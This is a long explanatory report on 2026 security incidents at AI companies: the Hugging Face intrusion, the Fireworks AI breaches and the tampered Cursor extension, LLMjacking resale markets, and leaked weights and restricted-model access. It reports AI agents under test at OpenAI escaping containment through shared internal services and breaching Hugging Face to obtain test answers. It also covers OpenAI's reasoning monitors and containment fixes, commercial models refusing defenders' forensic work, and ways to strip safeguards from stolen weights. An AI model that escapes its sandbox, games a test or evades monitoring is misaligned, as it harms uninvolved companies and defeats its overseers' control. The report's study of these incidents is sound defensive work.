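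Dubach warns that the intrusion went much further than the five datasets, which are only the customer content. The intruder also reached an internal database, production clusters and a few of Hugging Face's source code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to access stores of credentials and cluster keys, but the intruder still obtained a file containing 136 keys. It also gained some write access. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruder had copied the database in bulk or inserted anything into the software the company releases.

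The intrusion meets two of the three conditions for a major breach of an AI model. Hugging Face confirmed it, and the intruder read customers' files. But nobody has shown that it affected a model, its training data or its behaviour, and the five datasets seem to contain test problems and solutions rather than training data. It was still a serious breach of a company that distributes models, and the intruder had write permissions that might have allowed it to do much more.

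### Detecting and analysing the intrusion

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from the many false alarms among its security alerts. The system linked several signals that might have looked minor on their own, and together they pointed to an intrusion. After the attack, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches an employee within minutes on any day. The intruder had arrived on a Saturday, and the change suggests that weekend alerts had previously been slower.

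Investigators then had to work out what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's first notice mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events, and the replay page for its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* lists 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. At a minute per action, one person would need more than seven working weeks to read them. Many actions led nowhere, so investigators also had to separate real damage from failed attempts and decoys. Hugging Face had its own AI agents analyze the log and says they did in hours what would usually take days.

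Hugging Face first tried commercial models, which refused much of the work. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The investigators had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The investigators therefore also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

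Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued that defenders need access to nearly the best models "within hours or even minutes", according to WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports similar complaints from other security specialists. Providing such access is difficult for the model's developer because an attacker can also claim to be investigating an attack. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

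One compromise is to vet defenders in advance. OpenAI has a trusted access programme that gives approved defenders fewer restrictions, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the intrusion. Hugging Face advises companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A small company may not have the hardware to run one.

### Checking whether anyone changed the models

After a break-in, a model hub has several ways to check whether its files are still as their owners left them.

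If the hub records every change to a repository, with the time and the credential used, investigators can start by listing the changes made during the intrusion and looking for any that involved a stolen credential. Hugging Face had an unusual advantage because it recovered some of the intruder's own logs from an outside machine the intruder had used, and could compare them with its own records. But it could only reconstruct the actions in the logs it recovered, and it deciphered only most of the encrypted commands. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, makes the point that the published accounts are reconstructions from what the logging systems kept. An intruder with enough access might delete log entries, so it helps to send copies to a separate system that the intruder can't reach.

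Hashes can narrow the search. Suppose a hub with three million repositories recorded the hash of every file the day before an intrusion, and later finds that files in 20,000 repositories have changed. Investigators can concentrate on those 20,000, most of which will have changed through ordinary updates. This works only if the intruder could not also edit the recorded hashes. Outsiders can repeat the check for a popular model, since the developer still has the original and many users have their own copies, but the hub may hold the only copy of an obscure model.

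Version history shows what each update changed. TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* notes that Spaces keep users' code in a Git repository. Git, the system most programmers use to track versions, gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents and the previous version's identifier. Changing an old version therefore changes every later identifier, which anyone with an earlier copy can detect. But an intruder with an owner's stolen token can instead add a new version, which will look like an ordinary update by the owner in the history.

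The owner may be the only person who can recognise such an update as false, so Hugging Face had good reason to advise users to review recent activity on their accounts as well as replace their tokens.

Once the hub has rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled every stolen credential, the intruder should be unable to make further changes, so investigators only have to check changes made before then. If one stolen key still works, as probably happened at Aqua, they have to check later changes too. These steps reveal little about what the intruder has already done, and investigators have to copy a machine's disks before anyone rebuilds it, or they may lose evidence.

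Hugging Face says it rebuilt the compromised machines, cancelled the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that the company had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, but that figure is not in Hugging Face's first notice.

### "No evidence of tampering" and "verified clean"

On 16 July, Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces, and that it had "verified clean" its container images (such as Docker images) and published packages. The first phrase means that investigators looked for changes and found none, while the second implies that they compared the files with something they trusted, or otherwise established that the files were sound.

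The company's own software was probably easier to verify than the public models. The company builds its images and packages itself, so it can rebuild them from source code it has checked and compare the results. The millions of public models come from other people, who may change them at any time.

The value of finding no evidence depends on how likely the investigators were to notice tampering. If p is the chance of tampering before the checks and d is the chance that the checks would detect it, then the chance of tampering after a clean result is

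p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 10%. If the checks would catch tampering half the time, a clean result reduces the chance to about 5%. If they would catch it 99% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Investigators could report "no evidence of tampering" in both cases.

In the July intrusion, p was probably low from the start. The agents wanted the answers to a test, and altering public models would not have helped them. Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who wrote the technical account, said the intruder sent destructive commands to the company's cloud systems only in a mode that simulates their effects (quoted in Forlini). A criminal trying to spread a backdoor would presumably behave differently, so the same clean result would be less reassuring.

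By 27 July, Hugging Face was more definite, saying that no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected" apart from the five datasets. It had by then reconstructed the intruder's actions in detail, which is a reasonable basis for more confidence, but its summary does not mention comparing every public file with an earlier copy. The evidence makes tampering unlikely but does not show that every model is intact.

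### Spaces in 2024 and exposed Ray clusters

Hugging Face had announced an earlier intrusion on 31 May 2024, according to OECD's *Hugging Face Spaces Platform Breach Exposes Authentication Secrets* (2024). Someone had gained access to its Spaces platform, where applications store "secrets", the keys and tokens they use to connect to other services. In its *Space secrets leak disclosure*, Hugging Face said only that it suspected someone could have accessed some of these secrets. It cancelled the tokens it found among them and emailed their owners, but it could not cancel keys to other companies' services, which may also have been exposed.

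That incident led to changes that also make it easier to check for tampering. Hugging Face abolished tokens that belonged to a whole organisation, because they made it harder to trace an action to one person, and encouraged users to adopt tokens with narrower permissions. Someone who steals a read-only token for one repository can't use it to change a model. The 2024 notice was much vaguer than the 2026 accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone used the stolen secrets.

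Attacks on Ray clusters threatened an earlier stage of the pipeline. Ray is free software that spreads a training job across many computers. In 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were taking over clusters whose owners had left Ray's controls open to the internet. Ray did not require a password by default because its developer, Anyscale, expected users to run it on a private network. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the machines and collected the credentials they found there.

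If an intruder in a training cluster altered a model's weights, the change would be harder to detect than one made to a published model. The weights change constantly during training, so there is no finished version to compare them with.

### OpenAI's weaknesses and its plan to fix them

The July intrusion also exposed weaknesses at OpenAI, whose research systems should have contained the agents. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI concedes that blocking direct internet access was not enough, because the programs it was testing could still reach the internet indirectly through shared internal services. It also says it needs to stop programs, and any services they take over, from changing their own network restrictions. Its research systems often lacked the safeguards it uses in its public products.

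OpenAI's monitoring was uneven too. The company had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on staff who used the models for coding, and had paid less attention to research. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios reported that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

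The plan for hardening these systems has four parts:

- **Network access.** Research systems may contact only a short list of approved destinations, and OpenAI bars high-risk programs from both direct and indirect internet access. Separate firewalls enforce the limits.
- **Isolation.** High-risk code must run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one. One set of network controls surrounds the virtual machine, and another surrounds the whole cluster.
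- **Testing.** OpenAI will use its own models to search for security flaws regularly, and eventually continuously.
- **Monitoring.** All research systems will have the same basic monitoring, with extra sensors and decoys to reveal intruders. Staff will have a tool for stopping a test anywhere in the company.

Much of the plan depends on using several independent controls for the same purpose. If an intruder has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three controls, and getting past one doesn't help with the others, the chance of getting past all three is one in 1,000. But if all three depend on one shared service, an intruder who takes over that service may defeat them together, and the chance could be close to one in ten. OpenAI therefore also plans to isolate, restrict or replace the services that high-risk programs can still reach.

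These measures could protect model weights as well as contain agents. Developers train and store unreleased models in research systems, and a human intruder could steal them through the same indirect routes. OpenAI describes the network limits precisely enough for an outside auditor to test them, but its list of "Changes made" also includes a shutdown tool that it is still developing and continuous security testing that it is still working towards.

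OpenAI also says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had already studied the attack when it made this claim, and the monitor may do worse against a new one.

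## The Fireworks AI breaches

Unlike Hugging Face, which mainly distributes models, the inference provider Fireworks AI runs them for other companies, so it also handles what those companies' users type. Intruders got into Fireworks twice in October 2026 and took customers' keys, personal data and some incomplete AI models. One stolen key came from Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. Its theft led to a chain of others that ended with malware on Cursor's extension marketplace.

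### What an inference provider holds

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The company specialises in open-weight models, which its customers can use without buying chips or maintaining servers.

To answer a question, Fireworks needs the model, the question and a key that shows which customer to bill. It can discard the question and the answer immediately afterwards. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) explains that Fireworks does this by default in its inference service, a policy known as zero data retention.

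Fireworks has to keep much more for customers who train models there. Suppose a shop wants a model that answers complaints. It uploads thousands of old complaints as training data, fine-tunes an open-weight model on them, and tests each version with an evaluator, a small program that scores the answers. If the evaluator uses another company's model to do the scoring, it also needs a key to that company's service. Fireworks then holds the shop's training data, several versions of its model, its billing records and the other company's key.

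In its documentation, Fireworks AI advises customers to store such keys in its own system for secrets and never to put them in code or datasets. The system passes the keys to the evaluator as environment variables, which are settings that a program can read while it runs. This is sensible for each customer, since people copy and share code, but it also puts many companies' keys in one place.

Researchers had already reached customers' models and datasets at companies like Fireworks AI. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how the security company Wiz broke into Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core by uploading malicious models and escaping from the containers that separated customers. All three companies fixed the flaws. Better containers might not have stopped the first Fireworks intruder, who had valid credentials.

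### Two intrusions in under three weeks

On 6 October, Fireworks discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to read environment variables from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. The credentials belonged to an employee, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information*.

The second intrusion began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, they reached those machines through the provider and ran their own program. Fireworks detected them the same day and says it has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed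 Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers the misuse of its internal credentials |
| 9 October | Fireworks publishes its first notice and alerts Uber |
| 13 October | Uber establishes that the intruders reached drivers' personal data |
| 23 October | Attackers break into Fireworks' cloud provider |
| 24 October | The attackers reach Fireworks' development machines |
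| 29 October | A tampered extension appears on Cursor's marketplace |
| 2 November | Fireworks alerts Notion |
| 9 November | Fireworks updates its notice |

Fireworks blames the first intrusion on a well-known criminal group that wanted to resell access to AI models, but it has not named the group or said who was behind the second intrusion. The same people could have carried out both, but the different methods of entry don't support that.

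### Which intrusion exposed the models

In its first notice, Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets, training data, personal information or inference traffic. A month later, it said the intruders had also reached account and billing information. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes the update as saying they had also reached "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for "a limited set of accounts".

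The models that Fireworks specifically reports as exposed came from the first intrusion, though some news reports leave this unclear. 杨 lists the stolen data for both intrusions together, and Greig mentions the datasets straight after describing the second. Fireworks presents the incomplete models as something it discovered after publishing its first notice, which covered only the early-October intrusion, and Bloomberg reads the update the same way. Fireworks describes the second intrusion separately, as causing "additional customer data impact", a phrase vague enough to include more models.

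The models belonged to a few customers, whom Fireworks has not named. Nothing in the update suggests that the intruders got the weights of a leading closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

"Incomplete" could mean that the customers had not finished training the models or that the intruders copied only part of each file. This matters a lot because a half-trained model will still run, while half a file may be useless. 杨 takes it to mean unfinished models. If so, the thieves may have gained little from the underlying open weights, which anyone can download, and more from whatever the customers had added.

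Those additions can be small. Fireworks' training tools support LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of extra ones. RAND says a leading model's size helps defenders notice a theft, but that would not apply to a LoRA file, which may be no larger than a video. Fireworks has not said whether the stolen models were trained with LoRA.

The first intrusion meets all three conditions for a major breach of an AI model. It exposed models and datasets, Fireworks confirmed it, and it exposed people outside the company, so it is a clearer case than the breaches at Mercor and Hugging Face. But the models seem to have mattered mainly to the customers making them.

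Fireworks published its first notice three days after discovering the intrusion, so the lack of evidence of further access at that point meant little. Its delay in correcting the notice is harder to defend. Uber knew by 13 October that the intruders had reached personal information, according to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*, but Fireworks did not update its public notice for almost four more weeks. It may have been waiting for its Unit 42 investigators to finish checking. In the meantime, other customers who relied on the notice had little reason to look for stolen data.

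### Notion's chats and Uber's drivers

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, ran open-weight models on Fireworks for its AI assistant. Its Insights feature, which shows companies how their staff use AI, also used Fireworks to classify users' requests. Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that the stolen transcripts came from Insights and affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer.

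Fireworks first told Notion about the breach on the evening of 2 November, and Notion's developers initially thought the intruders had reached only synthetic test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack*. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer records might be involved, and two days later Notion had a confirmed list. The transcripts had no authors' names or workspace numbers, but they contained everything users had typed, including any passwords pasted into a chat.

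*Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links the transcripts to the second intrusion. Their theft seems to contradict Fireworks' statement that it has no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. Fireworks was probably referring to traffic through its inference service, whereas the Notion transcripts were in stored files. Notion deleted files from Fireworks' systems on 3 November, so Fireworks was evidently keeping some. Customers told "zero data retention" might reasonably expect it to cover stored files as well as inference traffic.

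Uber's loss affected far more people. The company said in an Oregon filing that it had notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. The intruders took names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers. Early reports put the number at 7,870 drivers because they included notices from only three states. Uber said in its November letter that it had found no misuse of the data, and it offered drivers free credit monitoring.

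Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its data at Fireworks, but they did not go off because the intruder was using Fireworks' own credentials. A customer's alerts are of little use against such an intruder unless the provider also reports what its own staff do and the customer can distinguish a thief from an engineer doing routine maintenance.

### From a Fireworks key to a tampered extension

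Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area where the two companies shared data. An attacker who got the key from Fireworks could read the files there but not change them. The files included records of users' coding sessions with Cursor's AI agent, mostly from 2025. Some of these records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed, as Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports.

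Cursor says these credentials affected under 0.01% of its customers. But the attacker also used them to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff use, and found old code repositories, support records and more credentials that users had sent to the support team. The attacker then used a stolen internal credential to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, where programmers get add-ons for their editor.

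The extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October and reached at most 5,000 users. It collected information about the user's computer and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access. Cursor said a key step would fail on most machines because it required administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The security company Phorion, which analysed the malware, agreed that a bug limited the damage on Macs. But it warned in Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) that the malware was still a significant threat, because it remained on the machine and showed the attacker which computers seemed to hold valuable keys.

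Cursor's first notice did not mention Fireworks. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, suggested the connection on a podcast but described the information as preliminary, and neither Cursor nor Fireworks had confirmed it by 7 November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Cursor confirmed the connection on 13 November. It had detected the attacker's last activity on 1 November. It has since cancelled the Fireworks key and moved its AI traffic to other providers. Cursor says the attacker did not reach its production systems, customers' code repositories or the Cursor app itself.

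In the attack on Cursor, as in the March campaign that reached LiteLLM, one stolen credential led to another. None of the thefts Cursor describes involved a leading developer's model. But an attacker who can change programmers' tools may be able to steal credentials from the programmers' employers, some of which may be AI developers.

### Fourteen platforms with no common cause

Fireworks was the earliest case on a list Wiz published on 30 October. The list covered nine platforms that programmers use to build or host AI applications, and by early November Wiz had added five more, including Nvidia's Brev. Wiz also noted unconfirmed claims on social media about RunPod, another platform.

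In many of these attacks, the intruders targeted environment variables, where customers keep their keys. Wiz alerted the hosting company Northflank on 30 October, and Northflank then told its customers to assume that all of theirs had been exposed. Zeabur, another hosting company, announced that it would close because of its breach.

The attacks had similar targets, but Wiz found no flaw that all the platforms shared and not enough evidence to attribute the attacks to one group. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp each reported signs of a swarm of AI agents, but this may only mean that several groups now use the same methods. OpenCode and CommandCode thought the thieves wanted access for distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Infobae notes that distillation could increase demand for stolen keys, but Wiz did not establish that any AI laboratory was behind the attacks.

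The count of 14 also includes only companies that reported incidents, so it probably misses some. But attackers were active well before October. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy servers run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions aimed at AI services between December 2025 and January 2026. October may have been unusual partly because so many attacks succeeded at companies that held other people's keys.

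### How stolen access makes money

The security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in 2024 for the use of stolen keys to run AI models. The word is modeled on cryptojacking, in which criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The model's provider bills the thief's requests to the key's owner and has no obvious reason to reject them, since the key is valid.

Wiz followed two keys that thieves had taken from one of the platforms. Somebody tested each key within 30 minutes by sending a single request from a home internet address that was also being used to test other organisations' keys.

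The thieves then made between 14 and 120 calls a day with the first key, apparently to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, they made about 800,000 calls to Amazon's Bedrock service in 30 hours, and roughly 90% succeeded before the owner stopped them. The second key was restricted, and nobody used it heavily until a week after the theft, when it turned up in what seemed to be a resale pool. Someone then made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded.

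At list prices, the two keys together cost their owners over $100,000, or roughly six cents per successful call. Google describes a much more expensive case in Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Thieves made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left a company with a bill of nearly $1 million, or almost $2 per call. The difference is probably due to the choice of model and the length of the requests, so the number of calls is a poor measure of the damage.

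Those thieves were supplying Jet Night, a service that sells unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google calls such services LLM Mixers. They combine many stolen keys and send subscribers' requests through whichever still work. Other criminals specialise in stealing the keys.

Some sellers charge even less. Google has found discounts of up to 97% on access to leading models, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026). At that discount, $1 million worth of use would bring in only $30,000, so the victim can lose over 30 times what the thieves earn. The thieves still profit because they pay nothing for the computing.

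Their main problem is that keys stop working. Jet Night has had several outages, which Google thinks happened because victims found the thefts and cancelled their keys. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the first account gets blocked, so they need a steady supply of new keys. A platform that stores keys for thousands of customers is an obvious place to look. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy* (2026), citing another Google study, reports that the average price of an AI account on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026, which suggests that demand is growing too.

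Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled several LLMjacking cases in 2026. In some cases, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day, and the total reached $1 million at some organisations. These cases were serious enough for companies to hire Mandiant, so the usual loss is probably much smaller.

### Which precautions would have helped

**Narrow and short-lived keys.** If both keys Wiz traced had expired after a day, they would have been useless by the time the heavy use began. But thieves who expected the keys to expire that quickly could have started at once, making about 130,000 calls an hour at the second key's rate.

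An intruder with a provider's internal credentials might be able to get around the limits of short-lived keys by requesting a new one whenever the old one expired. In a similar case from May 2026, an attacker used a permanent key to get temporary credentials and greater permissions, according to Shivam in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*.

Narrow permissions helped only partly. Cursor's key let the attacker read files but not change them, and that limit would have been enough protection if the files had not contained other credentials. The restrictions on Wiz's second key did not prevent a million successful calls.

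A spending cap is the most direct protection against a huge bill, if it takes effect quickly. The thieves supplying Jet Night spent about $125,000 an hour. A $5,000 cap enforced immediately would have stopped them in about two and a half minutes. If the billing system had taken 15 minutes to add up the charges, the company would have owed over $30,000.

The cap also has to cover the whole account. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who got around request rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting service accounts. Other intruders switched on AI services the victim had never used. A company could set the limit for unused services to zero, or at least have someone check when one is switched on, as Mandiant recommends.

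Reaching a cap may also cut off the company's own products. Some attackers run up a victim's bill just to cause harm, and they might be just as satisfied with an outage. Caps would not have helped Uber or Notion, because their loss was data.

**Removing secrets from stored sessions** could have stopped the attack on Cursor at its second step. Software can recognise many keys by their format, though it may miss a password mentioned in an ordinary sentence. If a company's sessions contained 10,000 credentials and its software removed 99% of them, an attacker would still have 100 to try. It would be safer for the company to cancel the credentials the software finds as well as delete them.

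xAI has had the same problem as Cursor. In July, a researcher found that its coding tool, Grok Build, sent the contents of a password file to xAI's storage without removing the passwords, according to The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026). The researcher had planted fake passwords in the file.

**Deleting old data.** Most of the sessions stolen from Cursor were from 2025, so they were at least nine months old. Deleting sessions after 90 days would have removed them before anyone broke into Fireworks. Developers often want to keep real coding sessions because they are useful for training and testing models. But a company could keep a cleaned copy on its own systems and give a supplier only what the current job needs.

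Deleting the data might also have been the best protection for Uber's drivers. Encryption alone would not have been enough, because a provider normally has to decrypt data before a model can process it, and an intruder with enough of the provider's access can read it too. Notion deleted its files from Fireworks within a day of the first warning, but that was ten days after the second intrusion.

Deleting a key from a platform does not disable it, so Fireworks reminds customers to cancel the key with the company that issued it, create a new one and check the records for requests they did not make. Fireworks has replaced its own affected credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment. It also temporarily stopped self-service uploads and downloads of datasets. On 9 November, it was still investigating and had not ruled out finding more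 victims.

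## Leaked weights and access to restricted models

The thieves at Fireworks took some incomplete models that belonged to its customers. Leading developers have also lost material, and headline writers tend to call all of these losses leaks. The table groups the main cases by what was lost.

| Case | What got out | How |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA (2023) | Complete weights | Somebody shared them after Meta gave them to researchers |
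| Mistral's "miqu" (2024) | Compressed weights of an older model | A customer's employee posted them |
| OpenAI's staff forum (2023) | Discussions of technical work | An intruder got into the messaging system |
| Google's chip and data-centre files (2022–23) | Trade secrets | An engineer copied them |
| Anthropic's Claude Code (2026) | A product's source code | Anthropic published it by mistake |
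| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Use of the model | People got in through a supplier |

### LLaMA and miqu

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass it on to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The largest model's 65 billion weights, at two bytes each, took up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Meta asked websites to remove their copies, but it could not delete the copies on people's own computers.

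The lasting harm is hard to estimate, because Meta released a better model, Llama 2, to the public that July.

An anonymous account uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face in January 2024. Users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. A watermark can help a developer work out who leaked a copy, but it doesn't stop anyone from running it. Mensch suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal.

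Neither leak required a break-in, because both developers had given the weights to outsiders. If 1,000 outsiders have a model and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

By early December 2026, no leading developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's complete weights. According to the Israeli news site Ynet, even an alarming *Financial Times* report that month on security at OpenAI and Anthropic contained no evidence of such a theft. This is only moderately reassuring, since a developer might not notice a theft or might not disclose it. The closest case is the leak of LLaMA's complete weights. In Meta's own tests, the largest version was competitive with the best models that other companies had described, but OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

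### A staff forum, an engineer and a packaging mistake

*The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that an intruder had gained access to OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The intruder took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI because the intruder had taken no customer information and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

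The public therefore learned of the intrusion from a newspaper, more than a year after it happened. OpenAI's reasons for not disclosing it would apply to many thefts of technical secrets, so other intrusions may have gone unreported.

Over about a year from May 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, used his access to copy thousands of pages about the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. According to prosecutors, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. During this time he was secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

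Ding stole documents rather than weights, but his case is the best-documented insider theft at a leading AI developer. Documents are tiny compared with a model, so a system that looks for huge transfers would not have detected the theft. Google did have software to detect staff removing confidential files, but passing the material through the notes program helped Ding avoid it.

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a debugging file in a new version of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anyone could use the file to reconstruct about half a million lines of the program's source code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that the incident was not a security breach and had exposed no customer data or credentials.

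Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, so its source code contains no weights. Competitors could learn from the code how Anthropic gets a model to work through long programming tasks, and attackers could search it for flaws. Programmers copied the code to GitHub within hours. GitHub then removed thousands of repositories at Anthropic's request, including many that Anthropic had not meant to target, and the company had to withdraw most of the request.

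### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it wanted these organisations to fix their systems first. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

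Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. One person already had permission to use Anthropic's models through contract work evaluating them. The group guessed Mythos's online address from the format Anthropic had used for other models. That format had been exposed in the breach of Mercor, a different supplier from the one through which the person had access.

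The source told Bloomberg that the group wanted to play with new models and had avoided cybersecurity tasks, preferring tasks like building simple websites. This may be true, but the group had an obvious reason to say so. The source also said the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

The day after the report, Anthropic confirmed it was investigating possible unauthorised access through a supplier, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company had found no sign that the access went beyond the supplier's environment or affected its own systems.

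Anthropic's August risk report gave a fuller account. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic says nobody took weights or customer data.

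This is probably the incident Bloomberg described. Both accounts involve Mythos Preview, contractors and April 2026, and two weeks is the time between the model's announcement and Bloomberg's report. But Bloomberg's source described an educated guess and existing permission, while Anthropic described a flaw and a stolen key. Both could be true if the group used more than one method.

Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. But by the time an outside tip alerted the company, the contractors had been using a restricted model for days or weeks. The model was also running without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic admits that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its suppliers and used its models in the same way.

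The case falls short of a major breach, because nobody has shown that it harmed or exposed anyone outside the company. It is more worrying as a test of restricted release, because even if a developer chooses its customers carefully, the restriction also depends on every supplier whose staff can reach the model.

### Why a developer can't take stolen weights back

Anthropic ended the misuse of Mythos by closing one access route. That would not have worked if the contractors had copied the weights, because they could then have run the model on other machines. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that a thief gets many of a leading model's abilities without paying for its development, which can cost billions of dollars. The thief can also run the model without the safeguards that the developer applies when it sells access.

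Some of those safeguards, such as filters that read each request, are separate programs on the developer's servers, and a thief can run the model without them. Others come from the model's training, but anyone with the weights can train the model further or edit out its tendency to refuse. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says of models with public weights that "those safeguards are gone", and the same would be true of models with stolen weights.

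A thief could also use the weights to attack the version that the developer still runs. In 2023, Zou and other researchers used the weights of open models to calculate strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. An attacker with a closed model's own weights could search for such strings without making any requests that the developer might notice.

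Stolen weights work without contacting the developer, so the developer can't cancel them as it could a stolen key. A court can forbid a company in its own country to use them, but it has little power over a foreign government or thousands of anonymous downloaders. Retraining produces a new model but doesn't change the stolen copy. Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but a model that can help someone make a weapon will still be able to do so when it is out of date.

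### Copying a model through its answers

Someone without the weights can still imitate a model by distillation, training another model on the answers it gives to a large number of prompts. In mathematical terms, the copier adjusts the second model to make the average of

−log p(y | x)

as small as possible, where x is a prompt, y is the original model's answer and p(y | x) is the probability that the copy gives to that answer. The average is lowest when the copy gives every possible answer the same probability as the original does. But the copier can only train on the prompts it has sent, and the copy may do badly on anything very different.

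Distillation can be cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for less than $600 in total. The result, Alpaca, followed instructions much as the OpenAI model did. Later that year, Gudibande and others found that such copies mainly picked up the original's style and were much weaker on facts and difficult problems. Copying works better when the answers include the reasoning. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made small models much better at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 answers from its own R1 model, most with the reasoning written out.

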